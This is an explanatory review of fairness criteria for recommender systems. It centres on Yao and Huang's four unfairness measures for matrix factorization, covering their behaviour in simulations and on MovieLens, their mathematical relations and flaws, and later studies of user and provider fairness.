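Several familiar fairness criteria are special cases of group envy-freeness. Suppose everyone values loan approval at 1 and refusal at 0. If neither group envies the other, their approval rates must be equal, which is demographic parity. Comparing only the borrowers who would repay in each group gives equality of opportunity, and separately comparing those who would default as well gives equalized odds. For loans, group envy-freeness therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as those criteria, and its main use is to extend them to decisions where people's preferences differ.

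Hossain and colleagues' other criterion, group equitability, requires the average value that people get from their own outcomes to be the same in both groups. The two criteria give the same results for loans but can differ for ads. Suppose group 0 wants only ad A, group 1 wants only ad B, and the platform shows B to everyone. Nobody envies anyone, since they all see the same ad, but only group 1 gets anything of value. This unfair outcome violates group equitability. However, showing B to group 0 and A to group 1 would satisfy it, even though nobody would get anything of value. Group equitability also requires comparing how much different people value things, which economists usually avoid.

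A finished classifier is much harder to repair when people's preferences differ. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing needs no information about preferences because it assumes that everyone wants the favorable decision. Hossain and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no method that ignores preferences can guarantee their criteria. Suppose one member of a group has a smaller chance of seeing a certain ad than people in the other group have on average. That person might care only about that ad while the rest of the group values all ads equally, and then the group as a whole would envy the other. To rule this out without knowing preferences, the platform has to show each ad to every member of the group with the other group's average probability for that ad. Group equitability is even more restrictive, because the only safe choice is to show every ad to every person with equal probability.

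The platform therefore has to use people's preferences when it trains the classifier. Hossain and colleagues did this in simulations with five ads, usually dividing users into four groups. Penalizing group envy during training reduced that envy by about half or more, compared with minimizing the platform's losses alone. Training against envy between individuals gave similar results but took much longer to compute. The simulations drew preferences and losses at random, so they show that the method can work but not how much envy real advertising causes.

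Mendez and Kampik (2026) propose a stronger link in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, a general framework for defining fairness measures. They claim that group fairness prevents envy between people who differ only in a protected attribute. Their proof assumes that equal group averages guarantee equal treatment of individuals, but one of their own examples shows that this is false. In it, a lender satisfies group fairness by approving two of three applicants in each group. One approved applicant and one refused applicant differ only in the protected attribute, so the refused one has reason to envy the approved one. Their general definition of group fairness also gives the same result however the lender allocates its loans, because, as written, it adds up the value each person places on every resource, including those the person did not receive.

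They also claim that individual fairness prevents envy among people with the same relevant attributes. This is true because individual fairness, as they define it, requires the lender to make the same decision about all of those people.

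## Yao and Huang's fairness objectives for collaborative filtering

The envy-based criteria require knowing how much each person values each outcome. A recommender has to estimate these values, and its estimates may be worse for one group than for another. Yao and Huang measure such differences and train a recommender to reduce them.

*Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a recommender as a program that predicts how each user would rate the items they haven't tried, then shows each user the items with the highest predicted ratings. Yao and Huang deal only with the predictions.

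### Matrix factorization

Yao and Huang use matrix factorization, a method of collaborative filtering that became prominent when a team used it to win Netflix's contest for predicting film ratings. It describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers, called a vector. One number in a film's vector might measure how serious the film is, and the matching number in a user's vector would then measure how much that user likes serious films. The program finds the numbers that best explain the ratings, without anyone choosing what they mean. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) points out that some of them have no clear interpretation.

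The predicted rating of item j by user i is

y_ij = p_i · q_j + u_i + v_j

where p_i is the user's vector and q_j is the item's. Their dot product, p_i · q_j, multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The term u_i is higher for users who rate generously, and v_j is higher for items that most people like.

Koren and colleagues give an example in which the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe, a critical user, gives 0.3 less than average. Without the vectors, Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic* is 3.9. If Joe's vector is (1, −0.5) and the film's is (0.8, 0.4), their dot product, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, raises the prediction to 4.5.

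To find the numbers, the program minimizes

J = (λ/2) × (‖P‖² + ‖Q‖²) + (1/|X|) × Σ (y_ij − r_ij)²

The sum runs over X, the set of recorded ratings, and r_ij is the rating the user gave. This part of the formula is the average squared error. ‖P‖² and ‖Q‖² are the sums of the squares of all the numbers in the user vectors and item vectors, and λ sets how heavily the program penalizes large numbers. Without this penalty, the program could fit a user's three or four ratings perfectly with extreme numbers that predict everything else badly. The objective is not convex, so the program improves the numbers in small steps until it reaches a solution that is good compared with nearby ones.

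Every recorded rating counts equally in the average squared error, so a group that supplies few ratings has little influence on the result. Most methods of this kind also assume that the missing ratings are missing at random. Yao and Huang cite research showing that the ratings people give differ markedly from their preferences over all items.

### How honest ratings lead to unfair predictions

Yao and Huang's main example is a program that recommends courses to students. Women received 18% of American bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2010, so most of the records of students liking computer science courses come from men. Even if every student rates courses honestly, the program may underestimate how much some women would like them.

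They simulate a school with four types of students and three types of courses. A student rates a course +1 if they like it and −1 if they don't. In each cell of the table, the first number is the chance that a student likes a course, and the number in brackets is the chance that the student rates it at all.

| Type of student | Courses most women like | Science courses | Courses most men like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
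| Women who don't enjoy science | 80% (60%) | 20% (20%) | 20% (10%) |
| Women who enjoy science | 80% (30%) | 80% (40%) | 20% (20%) |
| Men who enjoy science | 20% (10%) | 80% (30%) | 80% (50%) |
| Men who don't enjoy science | 20% (5%) | 20% (50%) | 80% (35%) |

Population imbalance means that some types of users are rarer than others. In the imbalanced version of the school, 40% of students are women who don't enjoy science, 10% are women who do, 40% are men who do, and 10% are men who don't. Half of the students are women, but only one in five of those women enjoys science.

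A student who has liked many of the courses that most women like and has rated nothing else is almost certainly a woman, and four out of five women in this school don't enjoy science. Women who enjoy science give science courses an average of 0.6 (80% give +1 and 20% give −1), and the other women give them −0.6. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is therefore 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.36. If she enjoys science, this is almost a full point too low. For a man who has liked many of the courses that most men like and has rated nothing else, the best guess is +0.36, which is almost a full point too high if he doesn't enjoy science. With equal numbers of all four types of student, both guesses would be 0.

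Observation bias means that some types of users are less likely to rate some types of items. It often comes from earlier recommendations, whether by people or programs, because students rarely rate courses that nobody suggested to them. Yao and Huang simulate a school with 200 men and 200 women. With the chances in the table and the imbalanced population, a course that most men like gets about 94 ratings from men and only 24 from women, so the program learns to predict ratings for that course mainly from men's ratings.

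Farnadi, Kouki and colleagues describe a similar problem with job recommendations in *A Fairness-aware Hybrid Recommender System* (2018). Employment records may contain plenty of evidence that women succeed as nurses, but a woman doesn't need recommendations for nursing jobs to succeed.

In a doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating, Understanding, and Mitigating Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (2021), Yao simulated 100 users in groups of 70 and 30 to test whether a smaller group gets worse predictions. The smaller group's predictions were no worse as long as its ratings followed the same pattern as the larger group's. They became worse when the smaller group had more varied tastes, noisier ratings or fewer ratings per person. When it had all three, its smaller size increased the errors further.

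Short vectors can also prevent a model from learning a minority's tastes. Suppose 90 users rate each of ten popular books 1 and each of ten niche books 0, while 10 users do the reverse. If each vector contains one number and the model has no other terms, it can reproduce only one of these patterns. Reproducing the majority's pattern gives a total squared error of 100, compared with 900 for the minority's, so the best fit predicts that the minority will rate every book 0. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) proves a general version of this result. It also shows that the majority can sometimes help by deliberately rating a niche item higher, which makes the minority's pattern large enough for the model to learn.

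Vectors with two numbers can reproduce the expected ratings of all four types in Yao and Huang's school. One number can separate the courses most women like from those most men like, and the other can represent science. If a model with such vectors predicts badly, the cause must be something other than the vectors' length, such as too few ratings, the penalty on large numbers or incomplete training.

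### The four measures

Yao and Huang divide users into a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group, such as women and men. For each item j, let d_j be the average prediction for the disadvantaged users minus the average rating they gave, and let a_j be the same difference for the advantaged users. A negative number means that the model underestimates how much a group likes the item. Both averages cover only the users who rated the item. With n items, the four measures are

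- value unfairness = (1/n) Σ |d_j − a_j|
- absolute unfairness = (1/n) Σ | |d_j| − |a_j| |
- underestimation unfairness = (1/n) Σ |max(0, −d_j) − max(0, −a_j)|
- overestimation unfairness = (1/n) Σ |max(0, d_j) − max(0, a_j)|

Yao and Huang compare these measures with non-parity, which is based on earlier work by Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues. Non-parity applies demographic parity to ratings by taking the difference between the average prediction for disadvantaged users and the average prediction for advantaged users.

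Suppose women give a course an average of 4.0 and men give it 3.0, and the model predicts 3.5 for everyone. The prediction error is then d = −0.5 for women and a = +0.5 for men. Value unfairness is |−0.5 − 0.5| = 1.0. Absolute unfairness is 0 because both errors are the same size. Underestimation and overestimation unfairness are both 0.5 because the model underestimates only the women's ratings and overestimates only the men's. Non-parity is 0 because the predictions are equal.

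The next table gives the results for this and some other predictions about the same course.

| Prediction for women, men | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation | Non-parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5, 3.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4.0, 3.0 (both correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3.5, 2.5 (both too low) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3.5, 3.0 (women too low) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
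| 4.5, 3.0 (women too high) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Value unfairness is zero if the model's average error is the same for both groups, in size and direction. It is largest when the model overestimates one group's ratings and underestimates the other's. In a course recommender, this could mean recommending science to men who aren't interested in it and not recommending it to women who are.

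Minimizing absolute unfairness equalizes the size of the errors across the two groups but ignores their direction. Yao and Huang intend the measure to detect when one group gets good predictions and the other gets poor ones. It does not distinguish between a program that steers women away from science and one that steers them toward it.

Underestimation unfairness matters most when a missed recommendation does more harm than an unnecessary one. For example, a gifted student may never hear about a subject in which she would excel. Overestimation unfairness matters when poor recommendations waste people's time. If users have to spend hours evaluating each suggestion, a program that overestimates only women's interest takes up more of women's time than men's.

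All four measures take the absolute value of the difference between the two groups for each item, so the score doesn't indicate which group gets the worse predictions. Swapping the two groups' errors would give the same score.

### From error rates to rating errors

Yao and Huang base their measures on Hardt and colleagues' idea of comparing predictions with true outcomes, so a fair model may predict higher ratings from women if women really like a course more. One reviewer of the paper described the measures as a general way to balance errors in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a yes or no.

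Value unfairness is closest to equality of opportunity when we apply it only to people with the same true outcome. Among applicants who would repay, the average outcome is 1, and the lender in the running example approves 0.8 of them in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1. The average errors are therefore 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and their difference of 0.3 equals the gap in true positive rates.

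Yao and Huang, however, average over everyone who rated an item, whatever rating they gave. For the lender, this means averaging over all applicants. It approves 56% of group 0, where 60% would repay, and 22% of group 1, where 30% would repay. The average errors are −0.04 and −0.08, so value unfairness is only 0.04. It is this small because loans to defaulters offset refusals of applicants who would repay. Another reviewer thought a closer equivalent of equality of opportunity would compare the accuracy of individual predictions.

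The measures also have a precedent in regression. Toon Calders and colleagues had proposed making a regression model's average errors equal across groups, and Yao and Huang credit them in an earlier workshop version of their paper, *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences* (2017).

### Adding a measure to the training objective

To reduce unfairness, Yao and Huang add one of the measures, U, to the quantity that the program minimizes:

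minimize J + U

Yao and Huang give accuracy and fairness equal weight, but a designer could change the balance by multiplying the unfairness term U by a number. The absolute value in each measure has a sharp corner at zero, which makes it harder to minimize in small steps, so they replace the outer absolute value with its square whenever it is below 1.

At each step, the program calculates each group's average error on every item, then adjusts the vectors and the other terms to reduce the total. For the course with a prediction of 3.5 for everyone, a penalty on value unfairness pushes the women's predictions up and the men's down. The penalty would also be zero if all the predictions were half a point too low, so the squared error is still needed to keep them close to the actual ratings.

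The penalty can counteract an imbalance in the data because it compares averages. For the course with 24 ratings from women and 94 from men, the men's ratings have about four times as much influence on the squared error as the women's, but the two groups' averages count equally in the penalty.

Unlike Hardt and colleagues' post-processing, the program needs each user's group only during training, because the prediction formula doesn't include the group.

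Calculating an unfairness measure takes about as much work as calculating the squared error, so the penalty should roughly double the training time. But training on the simulated school took 13.46 seconds without a penalty and 43.71 seconds with a penalty on value unfairness. Yao and Huang attribute the extra time to overhead in their software.

### Results on simulated courses

Yao and Huang simulated 400 students and 300 courses. They trained the model on the recorded ratings and tested it on the student-course pairs that had no recorded rating. Since they had designed the simulation, they could compare each prediction with the student's expected rating of the course, which was either 0.6 or −0.6.

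Yao and Huang began with ordinary matrix factorization and no penalty. The errors and all four kinds of unfairness were lowest when all types of students were equally common and equally likely to rate every course. Observation bias raised them, population imbalance raised them more, and the two together raised them most. A reviewer pointed out that this order might matter, since observation bias may be fixable while population imbalance requires deeper changes, if it can be changed at all. For example, a school could ask more women to try science courses, but it can't easily change how many of them enjoy science.

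They then added each penalty in turn, using vectors of two numbers and data with both problems. They averaged the results over three simulated datasets.

| Penalty | Squared error | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation | Non-parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.443 | 0.107 | 0.544 | 0.362 |
| Value | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 0.199 | 0.324 |
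| Absolute | 0.205 | 0.535 | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.400 | 0.294 |
| Underestimation | 0.269 | 0.512 | 0.401 | 0.060 | 0.456 | 0.357 |
| Overestimation | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.228 | 0.321 |
| Non-parity | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.453 | 0.124 | 0.573 | 0.251 |

Penalizing value unfairness reduced it by 62% and cut the squared error by 59%. This penalty also reduced overestimation unfairness more than penalizing overestimation directly did. Penalizing absolute unfairness was less successful. It made underestimation unfairness worse and reduced absolute unfairness by less than two other penalties did.

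Penalizing non-parity brought the average predictions for women and men closer together, but it raised value unfairness from 0.649 to 0.697 and did not improve accuracy. This supports Yao and Huang's argument that equal average predictions are the wrong goal when tastes differ.

Most of the unfairness in this simulation came from overestimation, although the example that motivated it was about underestimating women's interest in science. Yao and Huang report results for all three types of courses together, without separate results for science.

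It is surprising that a fairness penalty would more than halve the error. One likely reason is how Yao and Huang tested the model. Women who don't enjoy science rate 60% of the courses most women like but only 10% of the courses most men like. The model therefore learns about these women mainly from courses most women like, but the test consists largely of courses most men like. A penalty that gives more weight to scarce ratings should help in this test.

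The model without a penalty was also a weak baseline. Predicting 0 for every student and course would give a squared error of 0.36, only slightly worse than that model's 0.317. Part of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a badly fitted model. In the dissertation, Yao calls the drop in error surprising and is reluctant to draw conclusions from it, because it did not occur with real data.

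Some published details are also inconsistent. In Yao and Huang's chart of results without a penalty, the scale for value unfairness ends at 0.04 and the scale for error at 0.14, but their table gives 0.649 and 0.317 for what seems to be the same kind of data. In the rating probabilities above, men who don't enjoy science are more likely to rate science courses than men who do. The workshop version swaps these two rows, which makes more sense, but its table of results is identical.

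The results for non-parity are puzzling too. Yao and Huang report that population imbalance seemed to have no effect on it. But if the three types of courses are equally common, a perfect model of the imbalanced school would predict an average of −0.12 for women and +0.12 for men, a non-parity of 0.24. With equal numbers of each type of student, non-parity would be 0. The direction of their main results is plausible, but these problems are a reason not to rely on the exact sizes of the effects.

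### Results on film ratings

Yao and Huang ran a test on real data using the film ratings mentioned earlier, which come from the MovieLens collection. They kept only films in five genres (action, crime, musical, romance and science fiction) and only users who had rated at least 50 of those films. This left 2,953 users and 1,006 films. They split the ratings at random into training and test sets five times and averaged the results.

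| Measure | Without a penalty | With a penalty on that measure | Error with that penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 0.234 | 0.223 | 0.886 |
| Absolute | 0.126 | 0.124 | 0.887 |
| Underestimation | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.888 |
| Overestimation | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.885 |
| Non-parity | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.887 |

The error without any penalty was 0.887, so the penalties had almost no effect on accuracy. But only the penalty on non-parity achieved much. For a typical film, the model's average errors for women and men differed by a little under a quarter of a star. Penalizing value unfairness reduced that difference by about a hundredth of a star, or 5%.

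One possible explanation is that the test ratings had the same gaps as the training ratings. If women rarely rate a certain kind of film, they rarely rate it in the test set either, so better predictions about those films would barely affect the results. In the simulated school, by contrast, the test set consisted of exactly the ratings missing from the training data.

Chance may also account for much of the remaining unfairness. Suppose a model has no bias against either group, but its predictions of individual ratings are typically off by 0.9 stars. If ten women in the test set rated a film, their average rating will typically differ from the average prediction by about 0.9/√10, or 0.3 stars, by chance. Value unfairness counts this as a difference between the groups, and no penalty during training can remove it. In the simulation, Yao and Huang avoided most of this noise by comparing predictions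 with expected ratings.

Later tests also suggest that the penalty method has modest effects. In the dissertation, Yao used a smaller MovieLens dataset and tried to reduce the error for whichever group had the worst predictions. For women, a penalty lowered the error from 1.029 to 1.013, while learning a separate value of λ for each user lowered it to 0.967. For users aged 52 to 59, the penalty raised the error from 1.045 to 1.089. Yao suspects that the penalty method overfits because it measures accuracy and fairness on the same data, whereas the other method sets some ratings aside to choose the values of λ.

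Farnadi and colleagues filtered the larger dataset in the same way as Yao and Huang and reported better accuracy and fairness than an earlier fair recommender. Their system also used data on users' age, sex and occupation and on film genres, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their fairness rules.

### What Yao and Huang leave open

No single penalty did best on every measure, so Yao and Huang advise designers to decide which kind of unfairness matters most in their application. They also suggest penalizing underestimation and overestimation together. They report that this keeps the other forms of unfairness low, but their tables include no figures for the combination.

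Yao and Huang warn that a model that is fair on its training data may not be fair on new data if ratings are very sparse. Yao explains in the dissertation that the average error for an item is unreliable when only a few people in a group have rated it. This is a difficulty for the method because a shortage of ratings from one group is one of the problems it is meant to address.

The measures cover fairness to users but not to the people whose work the program recommends. A course recommender could predict ratings equally well for female and male students while consistently underestimating the ratings of courses taught by women.

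They also assume that ratings reflect people's true preferences. A woman who loves physics may give a physics course a low rating because the other students made her feel unwelcome. If the model predicts such ratings correctly, all four measures are zero, even though the recommender will steer other women who love physics away from the course. Yao and Huang think that correcting this may require information beyond the ratings or changes outside the recommender, such as making the classroom more welcoming.

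## Where the collaborative-filtering objectives fail

Even if every rating is honest, all four of Yao and Huang's measures can be zero while a model gets every woman's ratings wrong. For each item, the measures average the prediction errors within each group before comparing the groups, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model's predictions for each course are 2 points too high for half of the women, 2 points too low for the other half, and exactly right for every man. The average error is zero for both groups, so value, absolute, underestimation and overestimation unfairness are all zero.

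### How the four measures are related

Absolute unfairness can never exceed value unfairness. Because d = (d − a) + a, the size of d is at most |d − a| + |a|, so |d| − |a| is at most |d − a|. The same argument with the groups swapped puts the same limit on |a| − |d|. For every item, then,

−|d − a| ≤ |d| − |a| ≤ |d − a|

Absolute unfairness is the size of the middle term, and value unfairness is the term on the right. Averaging over items preserves the inequality.

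Yao and Huang give an example that breaks this rule. A model is off by 2 points "in either direction" for women and by at most 1 point for men, and they conclude that absolute unfairness is high while value unfairness may be low. This can't happen under their formulas. If the women's errors on a course cancel, then d = 0 and both measures equal |a|, which is at most 1. If they are all in the same direction, both measures are at least 1.

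Value unfairness also equals underestimation plus overestimation unfairness on every item. If the model overestimates both groups, underestimation unfairness is zero and overestimation unfairness is |d − a|. The reverse holds if it underestimates both. If it overestimates one group by x and underestimates the other by y, overestimation unfairness is x, underestimation unfairness is y, and value unfairness is x + y. Absolute unfairness is then the difference between x and y. In all cases,

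value = overestimation + underestimation

absolute = |overestimation − underestimation|

An item's underestimation and overestimation unfairness therefore determine the other two measures. Penalizing underestimation and overestimation together, as Yao and Huang suggest, is the same as penalizing value unfairness, apart from the smoothing during training.

The published results do not quite fit the equation. On the simulated courses, when the model has no penalty, underestimation and overestimation unfairness add up to 0.107 + 0.544 = 0.651, but the reported value unfairness is 0.649. On the MovieLens films, they add up to 0.107 + 0.153 = 0.260, but the reported value is 0.234. The MovieLens gap is between 0.025 and 0.027 for all six versions of the model. Rounding accounts for at most 0.0015 of it, and averaging over items and trials should preserve the equation, so the published figures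 can't all follow from the published formulas. The gap is more than twice the 0.011 by which the penalty reduced value unfairness on those films.

### Errors that cancel within a group

Cancellation can hide the very harm that Yao and Huang wanted to measure. In their simulated school, a program that can't tell which women enjoy science does best to predict −0.36 for all of them. This is 0.96 too low for the one in five who enjoy science and 0.24 too high for the rest, so the average error for women is

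0.2 × (−0.96) + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0

The program predicts +0.36 for men, and their average error is also zero. If every student rates the courses, all four measures are zero, so a penalty on any of them would not help the women who would love science but never hear about it.

*Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Vassøy and Langseth, 2023), a survey of fairness to users, describes a version of absolute unfairness that avoids some of this. It takes the absolute value of each user's error before averaging, so errors of +2 and −2 no longer cancel. In the example with the misjudged women, it gives 2 instead of 0. It also fits Yao and Huang's own example, because it counts large errors in both directions as poor service.

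However, this version still does not detect the problem in the school. The average size of the error is 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.384 for women, and it is the same for men. The problem appears only when we compare students who enjoy science, where the average error is −0.96 for women and −0.24 for men. For loans, equality of opportunity similarly compares groups among applicants who would repay.

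### Later tests of fairness methods

In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) collected 15 published methods for treating users more fairly and got eight of them working with the original authors' code. Yao and Huang's method was not among them. Boratto and colleagues trained and tested the eight methods under the same rules on MovieLens and on a small Last.fm music dataset with 268 users.

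One method, by Ashokan and Haas, directly corrects the average errors measured by value unfairness. It calculates each group's average error on each item in the training data and adjusts new predictions accordingly. On MovieLens, women's typical error was 0.030 stars larger than men's with one underlying model and 0.034 larger with another. The correction changed neither gap, which is unsurprising because shifting a group's average error does not change how widely the errors spread around it.

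Most of the other methods also achieved little on MovieLens, changing the gap in error between men and women by 0.010 or less. The exception was a method by Kamishima and colleagues designed to make predicted ratings independent of sex, a form of demographic parity. Two of its three versions reduced the difference between the predictions for men and women from 0.056 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1, but increased women's disadvantage in error from 0.029 to 0.046. This result independently supports Yao and Huang's case against parity in recommenders.

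The two largest improvements came on Last.fm. One method cut the gap between the sexes from 0.145 to 0.029 while overall error fell from 1.490 to 1.189, and another cut it from 0.151 to 0.038 while error fell from 1.609 to 1.283. These two models were initially the least accurate on that data. On MovieLens, where they fitted much better, the same methods barely changed the gap. As in the simulated school, a fairness method's gains may come mainly from repairing a badly fitted model.

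A fairness method can also do well on its own measure and badly on another. *Reproducing FACTER* (2026) examines a fairness method for recommenders based on language models. In some experiments, the method reduced violations of its own fairness constraint from around 40 to fewer than 10. But on MovieLens, recommendations depended more on users' stated characteristics with the method (0.702) than with a neutral baseline (0.667).

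### Missing ratings

The averages in the four measures cover only the people who rated an item, and those people may not be typical. In the simulated school, women who enjoy science are a fifth of all women, but they are twice as likely as other women to rate a science course, so they make up a third of the women who rate it. The average recorded rating from women is therefore −0.20, while the average over all women would be −0.36. For men, the recorded average is 0.25, while the average over all men would be 0.36.

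A model that predicts −0.20 for every woman and 0.25 for every man scores zero on all four measures. Over all the students, its predictions are 0.16 too high for women and 0.11 too low for men, so its actual value unfairness is 0.27. Such errors are visible only in a simulation, because with real film data nobody knows how people would have rated the films they left unrated.

If no woman has rated an item, the formula divides by zero. Yao and Huang give no rule for this case. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) argues that researchers often propose fairness measures, and others adopt them, without working out which recommendations would get the best and worst scores or when the measures are undefined.

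### Ratings and ranked lists

Recommenders usually show users a short list of the items with the highest predicted ratings, without the ratings themselves, so an error matters to users only if it changes that list. If a model underestimates every film by half a star for every woman and makes no errors for men, value unfairness is 0.5, yet every woman still sees the correct list. Suppose instead that every woman would rate physics 4.3 and design 4.2, and the model's only error is to predict 4.15 for women's ratings of physics. Value unfairness over the two courses is only 0.075, but design replaces physics at the top of every woman's list.

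Which group is worse off can even depend on whether one measures rating errors or the quality of ranked lists. Boratto and colleagues measured both for two age groups of MovieLens users. They scored the lists with NDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the items a user went on to choose appear near the top. Every model they tested predicted ratings more accurately for the smaller age group but gave it worse lists, so a designer who looked only at rating errors would try to help the wrong group. With one common method, which bases predictions on similar users, the smaller group's rating error was 0.047 lower than the larger group's, but its NDCG was also 0.028 lower.

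In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021) studied ranked lists on a larger scale, repeating a 2018 study by Michael Ekstrand and colleagues with MovieLens and a Last.fm dataset of 358,868 users. They hid a fifth of each test user's items, had a standard recommender rank 1,000 suggestions, and checked where the hidden items appeared. Measured by NDCG, women got worse lists than men on both datasets, and list quality fell steadily with age. Some of the differences between men and women were not significant on other metrics.

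They then trained a second model to predict how good each user's list would be. The best predictor was how much the person had used the service, ahead of age and sex, but usage itself differs by age and sex. On Last.fm, 16% of men and 11% of women were in the heaviest of seven usage bands, and 24% of users aged 34 or over were in the lightest, compared with 11% of those aged 18 or under. Some of the gap between groups may therefore come from a lack of data about their members, which a penalty during training can't supply. Neophytou and colleagues point out that poor recommendations may also reduce usage, because people who get them have less reason to keep using the service.

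### Groups and individuals

Yao and Huang's measures compare two groups and require data on which group each user belongs to. In the larger Last.fm dataset, 9% of users had not given their sex and 20% had not given their age. How researchers define the groups also affects what they find. Neophytou and colleagues saw the steady decline with age on Last.fm only after they had put roughly equal numbers of users into each age band. Boratto and colleagues had to merge MovieLens's seven age ranges into two because many of the methods they tested can handle only two groups.

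The measures are easy to extend to more than two groups. Vassøy and Langseth describe one that replaces the difference between two groups' errors with the standard deviation across any number of groups. Suitable data is harder to find. They counted 27 studies of fairness to users that relied on MovieLens and four that used the next most popular single dataset. They note that biased film recommendations do much less harm than a program that steers women toward badly paid careers, but few public datasets cover jobs.

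Another approach does without groups and compares individual users. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, start from the rule that similar people should receive similar treatment. They found that existing measures covered only half of it. Some compared how good people's recommendations were, without asking whether the people were alike, and one compared the items that similar people received, without asking whether those items were any good. Their own measure adds up, over all pairs of users u and u′,

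sim(u, u′) × |S(u) − S(u′)|

where sim is the similarity of the two users' histories, from 0 to 1, and S is the quality of a user's recommendations. Suppose half of one user's recommendations are relevant and only a tenth of another's are. The pair contributes 0.36 if their similarity is 0.9, but only 0.04 if it is 0.1.

One test of the measures began with good recommendations for every user and replaced them with irrelevant ones for a further 10% of users at a time. Unfairness should be greatest when half of the users have good recommendations, and it should disappear when nobody does. The new measure followed this pattern, as did the standard deviation of recommendation quality. Some of the other measures kept rising as more users received irrelevant recommendations, and others barely changed.

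The new measure's weakness is that it relies on recorded histories to determine which users are similar. A woman who would love physics but has never come across a physics course has a history unlike those of the men who share her interest. Because her measured similarity to them is low, the measure gives little weight to the gap between her recommendations and theirs. It does not require data on her sex, but observation bias still affects it.

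Baidya, Patra and Dash (2026), in *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System*, try to improve recommendations for badly served individuals by adding predicted data to their histories. They select users with poor recommendations or short histories and use a second recommender to predict what else each would like. They then add these predictions to one user's history at a time and retrain the model. If this improves either that user's recommendations or the total across all users, they include the user in a final round of additions. This rule can therefore make a badly served user's recommendations worse when doing so improves the total.

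On a small MovieLens dataset, their method reached an NDCG of 0.199, compared with 0.096 for the best of four earlier fairness methods. The methods did not all use the same underlying recommender, so part of the advantage may come from a better starting model, a flaw Cruz and Hardt also found in tests of fair classifiers. The choice of users is a bigger problem. Baidya and colleagues kept only users and products with at least ten interactions, which reduced one Amazon dataset from 1,210,271 users to 1,340. Yao and Huang similarly kept fewer than half of MovieLens's 6,040 users. Such filters remove the users for whom a recommender has the least data, who are likely to be among the worst served.

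### Users and providers

Yao and Huang's measures leave out providers, the people whose work a recommender suggests to users. Users and providers have the most direct stake in a recommender's fairness, according to *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021). Making a recommender fairer to one side can disadvantage the other.

Earlier research had found that a platform could be fair to providers without giving users worse recommendations. For example, if 1,000 listeners each receive one song and there are ten artists, a platform can guarantee every artist 100 listeners and still give most people something they like. In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) tested whether this holds when each user receives several recommendations. They used film ratings, Amazon product reviews and simulated data, and required every item to reach a minimum number of users. With one recommendation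 per user, the requirement barely reduced the relevance of recommendations. With ten, the strictest version reduced relevance by 15% to 25%. The loss grows because each user has only a few favorites, and the remaining places must go to items they like less.

Both results need qualification. The film dataset has 943 users and 1,680 films, so with one recommendation per user, not every film can be shown to someone. On the full dataset, the requirement therefore imposes no constraint and causes no loss. The other two datasets provide better evidence because they have as many users as items. The 15% to 25% loss comes from an extreme policy. With 10,000 Amazon users, 10,000 products and ten recommendations per user, the strictest version shows every product to exactly ten people, however good or bad it is. The study also assumes that users pay equal attention to every place on a list.

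Seputis and colleagues also examined groups of users with different tastes. When they maximized average relevance or the relevance for the worst-off individual, some groups received recommendations 20% to 40% less relevant than others. Minimizing the losses of the worst-served groups narrowed these differences with little harm to anyone else, even with a guarantee for providers. A platform can therefore pursue fairness to users and providers at the same time, at least in simulations where the groups never change.

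### Equally bad recommendations

Making recommendations worse for the better-served group also reduces all four of Yao and Huang's measures. Suppose a model underestimates every course by 0.5 for women, cannot improve on this, and predicts men's ratings exactly. Men supply 80% of the ratings. If the model lowers all of its predictions for men by t, the average squared error rises by 0.8t², while the smoothed penalty on value unfairness falls from 0.25 to (0.5 − t)². The total is lowest at about t = 0.28, so training makes the predictions for men 0.28 points too low without improving those for women.

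Yao and Huang's film results show no sign of leveling down on this scale, because overall error hardly changed. But the paper does not report errors for men and women separately, so a small loss for one group could have gone unnoticed.

Leveling down occurred in Boratto and colleagues' tests. One method, by Ekstrand and colleagues, discards some of the data so that men and women are equally represented. With four models on MovieLens, it narrowed the gap in rating error between men and women by 0.005 to 0.010, but overall error rose by 0.009 to 0.017. In every model, overall error rose by more than the gap shrank, so predictions must have gotten worse for both men and women. A likely reason is that women's predictions also depend on what the model learns from men's ratings.

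Measures based on ranked lists have the same weakness. *Recommender Systems Fairness Evaluation via Generalized Cross Entropy* (Deldjoo, Anelli and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two groups of three users, each of whom receives three recommendations. One recommender finds a single relevant item for each user. Another finds as many as possible, which is nine for one group but only seven for the other, because two users in that group like only two of the available items. An equality-based measure gives the first recommender a perfect score and the second a slightly worse one, although the second is better for all six users.

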